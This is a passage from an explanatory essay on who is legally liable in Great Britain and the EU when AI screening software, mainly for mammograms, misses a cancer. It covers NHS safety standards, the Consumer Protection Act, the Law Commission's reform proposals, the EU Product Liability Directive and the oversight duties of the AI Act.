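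When two radiologists read a mammogram, the NHS trust that employs them is liable if either is negligent. If an AI replaces the second radiologist, as in one group of the British EDITH trial, the woman can allege negligent reading by only one employee. To claim against the trust over the AI's reading, she would have to show that the trust was negligent in choosing, setting up or supervising the system.

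### What the hospital has to do before switching the system on

Two NHS safety standards in England would help her make that case. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician, and keep a log of the ways the system could harm patients. For each hazard, the organisation estimates its likelihood and severity, chooses measures to reduce it, and records why the remaining risk is acceptable.

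One hazard is that the AI gives a visible cancer a low score and the radiologist, reassured, clears the woman. After the British mammogram experiment, a trust would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. If the trust's hazard log omits it, the woman's lawyers can use the omission as evidence of carelessness. Even if the log lists the hazard and relies on the radiologist to search every image before consulting the AI, the lawyers can ask whether the trust allowed enough time for that.

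The trust also needs to hear about errors. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices, but Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians do not know it covers AI. Without such reports, each hospital might treat its own missed cancer as an isolated case, even if the same software is missing similar cancers elsewhere.

### The gap in the 1987 Act

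The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets an injured person claim from a producer without proving fault, as long as she shows that a defect in the product caused her injury. But Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) explains that the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and that its examples of goods include crops, ships and aircraft. The taskforce concludes that the Act typically covers AI only when it is inside a tangible product.

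The result is rather arbitrary. The Act would probably cover PathFinder, the AI that doctors tested in Kuala Lumpur, because it comes built into a retinal scanner. The Act probably would not cover the same algorithm if a hospital bought it as a download, although the risk to the patient would be the same.

A woman harmed by stand-alone software can still sue its developer for negligence, but she has to show that the company was careless in designing, testing or updating it. A claim under the Act is not easy either, even where the Act applies. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says in *Product liability* that there are few reported cases, and that they suggest serious difficulty in proving defect and causation when the product is technically complex.

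### Clinicians as a "liability sink"

In June 2026, Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* warned that this gap could turn clinicians into a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system that others control. A clinician may face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. The report asks the government to classify AI systems as products, so that developers would be liable for defects without proof of fault.

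One of its two hypothetical cases closely resembles the missed mammogram. A 64-year-old man with a three-month cough has a chest X-ray. An AI checks it first and highlights nothing. Reassured, the radiologist reports no significant abnormality apart from a prominence near the right lung, which they attribute to the aorta. Six months later, new scans show lung cancer that has spread to the bones, and the man dies within months.

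Medical Protection argues that both the radiologist and the developer should be liable. It also reports that a later review of the first X-ray found an abnormality that should have led to further tests. On those facts, the radiologist was probably negligent whatever the AI did. The case supports making the developer share the cost, but not clearing the radiologist of fault.

The case also shows why the warning about clinicians applies unevenly. If the radiologist worked for the NHS, the trust would pay. If a court found reliance on the AI reasonable, nobody on the clinical side would be liable and the man's family might recover nothing, which is a gap in the patient's protection. The liability sink is mainly a concern for clinicians in private practice whom a court finds negligent, and Medical Protection would itself support many of them.

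Changing the definition of a product to include stand-alone software would help the NHS recover compensation from developers. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who has compensated a patient can recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same harm. At present, a trust seeking a share from a developer usually has to prove negligence or rely on its contract. After the change, it could instead show that the software was defective.

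Contracts are an unreliable substitute for product liability. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026), the Medical Protection Society told Irish officials that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how well their systems perform.

A 2025 white paper that Medical Protection's charitable foundation helped to produce recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. This might make it clearer that the clinician made the decision, but it would not necessarily prevent errors. The optometrists at Moorfields did worse when they saw an overlay of detected features as well as the AI's diagnosis.

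### The government's response so far

The government has not promised the law that Medical Protection wants. It has acted mainly through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. The agency set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose call for evidence drew 761 responses. Between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. People with a complaint about the law are more likely to answer such a call, so these figures do not measure opinion among clinicians or patients generally.

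The commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes one that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including for controlling risks. Another is that providers should train their staff to use AI. On 6 October, the government said it would take all 44 forward, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The announcement did not immediately change the law, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes.

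Clearer contracts would help a trust recover money, but they would not give the injured woman a claim against the developer. That depends on product liability law, on which the Law Commission is consulting from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes that software and AI systems should count as products however a company supplies them. Its final report should follow in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

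### When would a missed cancer be a defect?

Calling software a product settles only part of the woman's claim, because every screening system misses some cancers. The 1987 Act treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Law Commission proposes to keep this test and add seven principles, any one of which would be enough to show a defect. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* lists them. Four seem most useful for a missed cancer:

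| Proposed ground for finding a defect | What the woman might argue |
|---|---|
| People lacked enough information to decide whether to accept the risk | The developer did not disclose that the AI often misses cancers in dense breasts |
| A warning obscured or downplayed the risk | The developer gave an overall sensitivity that hid the weakness |
| The producer could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits | More training images of dense breasts would have corrected it |
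| Other products with comparable or greater benefits were materially safer | A rival system misses far fewer cancers without more false alarms |

The last ground would make independent comparisons, such as the north-east London study of eight retinal systems, very useful to patients. But if a rival system was more sensitive only because it flagged nearly everyone, as one did in northern India, the developer could reply that the rival's benefits were not comparable. According to Mondaq, the principles are unlikely to change the outcome of most cases about medicines and medical devices, because regulators have already weighed these products' risks against their benefits.

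The Law Commission also proposes a new procedure for cases in which a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The developer could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50%, or contest it and have to prove that the product was not defective. If the woman's full damages were £200,000, accepting would cost about £100,000. Ignoring legal costs, a developer would do better to contest if it thought it had more than an even chance of disproving the defect.

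This would not help with causation. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the Law Commission is seeking views on a presumption that the defect caused the injury, but does not propose one. The woman would still have to show that a system without the defect would have led to a recall, which is hard to do if the radiologist saw the AI's score from the start.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

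Directive (EU) 2024/2853 goes further by covering software in any form, including a service that runs on the developer's own servers (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under EU law, a person cannot normally rely on a directive alone when suing a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the woman might have to wait for national legislation before she could use the new rules against a developer.

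The Directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A developer remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the improved version of MASAI's software would not by itself make the older version defective.

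The woman's main difficulty is getting evidence, because the developer holds most of it. Under the Directive, once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant has shown them to be likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

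| | Great Britain now | Law Commission's proposals | EU, under the new Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software | Probably not a product | A product | A product |
| Help in proving a defect | None in the Act | Limited presumption, or reduced damages | Several presumptions |
| Help in proving causation | None in the Act | None proposed | Presumption in some cases |
| Final time limit for injuries that appear late | 10 years | 25 years | 25 years |

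This could make a large difference to the woman whose mammogram the AI scored as low risk. If the disclosed records showed that the developer knew its system often missed her type of tumour but did not warn hospitals, she could argue that the system was defective and ask the court to presume that the defect contributed to the missed diagnosis. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed her, because the Directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's fault. The developer could later seek a share of the compensation from the hospital, if national law allows it.

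If the AI flagged the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the Directive would help the patient very little. Since the software was right, she would need to argue that it was defective in some other way, for example because its display made important flags easy to overlook. Her claim would mainly be against the hospital or the radiologist, under national negligence rules.

Under the Directive, a developer cannot limit what it owes an injured person, but a contract may still limit what a hospital can recover from the developer after compensating that person. Medical Protection's summary of the Directive is therefore too broad when it says that manufacturers cannot use contracts with healthcare organisations to dilute their responsibility. Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so a hospital cannot use it to claim for its own losses.

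The rules will probably differ within the United Kingdom as well. Medical Protection expects the Directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, under post-Brexit arrangements. A woman screened in Belfast could then have a claim against a developer that she would not have if she were screened in Liverpool.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The Directive covers compensation after an injury, while the EU's AI Act sets duties meant to prevent injuries. Diagnostic software generally counts as "high-risk" under the Act because an independent body must assess it as a medical device before sale.

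Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names.

Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings alone seem to have little effect on how clinicians respond to wrong advice. A developer might meet this part of Article 14 with a warning and some training material, without showing that these help radiologists reject more of the system's errors. A stricter reading would require the developer to test the display with radiologists on cases the AI gets wrong.

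Article 26 requires the hospital, as an institution, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital learns of a serious incident, it must inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer may appear two or three years after the mammogram, and a hospital that had deleted its logs could lose the best evidence of what the radiologist saw.

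These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where most requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly. If that becomes law, oversight of screening software would depend mainly on medical device rules.

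A breach of the AI Act does not automatically entitle a patient to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue careless users of AI as well as its makers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree on it. The EU has therefore made it easier to sue the developer, while the rules for claims against the hospital and the radiologist still vary from country to country.

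### Should developers carry more of the cost?

Medical Protection's best argument for shifting liability to developers is that only developers can prevent some errors. A developer chooses the training images and the tests, and can correct a weakness in the software at every hospital at once. A radiologist cannot tell from one mammogram that the software tends to miss a certain kind of tumour.

Some errors arise from how a clinic uses the system, for example when it pairs the software with a camera the developer has not validated. Hospitals choose the equipment and decide how long radiologists have for each image. Several companies may also share the blame. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes a diagnostic system in which one company supplies the underlying model, another prepares the data and a third writes the surrounding software. It would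 be unfair to make one company pay for everything, but worse to make the patient work out which was at fault. The patient should be able to claim in full from one defendant, which can then pursue the others for their shares.

The Law Commission reasons that manufacturers can generally absorb and spread losses better than individual consumers can. This insurance argument is weaker in the NHS than elsewhere because, unlike a consumer, an NHS trust has a state scheme that already spreads its losses across taxpayers, probably more reliably than a small software company could.

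Developers would also pass much of the cost back to the NHS in their prices. Suppose a system screens a million women, of whom 6,000 have cancer, and misses 600 of the cancers. If one in 20 of the women whose cancer was missed won £100,000 from the developer (the claim rate and damages are invented), the total would be £3 million, or £3 for every woman screened. The NHS might pay that £3 in licence fees instead of damages. It would gain only if the risk of paying damages led the developer to make a system that missed fewer cancers, or if a safer rival could charge less.

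Both sides claim that their preferred rules would encourage the use of AI. Medical Protection expects doctors to adopt it faster if they know where liability lies. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the British technology industry body techUK, reports its members' view that unclear liability creates a climate of fear for developers and hospitals. Both arguments support clear rules but not necessarily strict liability, since a law that made hospitals pay for everything would be just as clear.

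Strict liability could also give developers a reason to lower the score at which their systems flag an image, much as fear of lawsuits pushes American radiologists to recall more patients. Hospitals and patients would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

Clinicians might check less carefully if someone else paid for their mistakes, as in the economic model of an AI-assisted physician, but this concern has limited force in the NHS because radiologists there do not pay damages under the present rules either. Professional discipline would still give them a reason to search the image, and most clinicians do not need a financial reason to avoid missing a cancer.

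The trust's incentives would change more, because if it could recover most of its losses from the developer, it would have less reason to test the system on local patients or give radiologists enough time to read images properly. Courts could limit this by leaving a careless trust with a substantial share of the damages. Splitting the cost this way also fits Medical Protection's lung cancer case better than making the developer pay all of it.

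Even then, some women would receive no compensation, because an AI that works as described still misses some cancers, and a careful radiologist may be unable to see some of those tumours either. If the developer disclosed the error rate and no comparable system did better, the product was probably not defective and nobody was negligent. Compensating these women would require a scheme that pays for missed cancers regardless of fault, and neither the Directive nor the Law Commission's proposals would create one.
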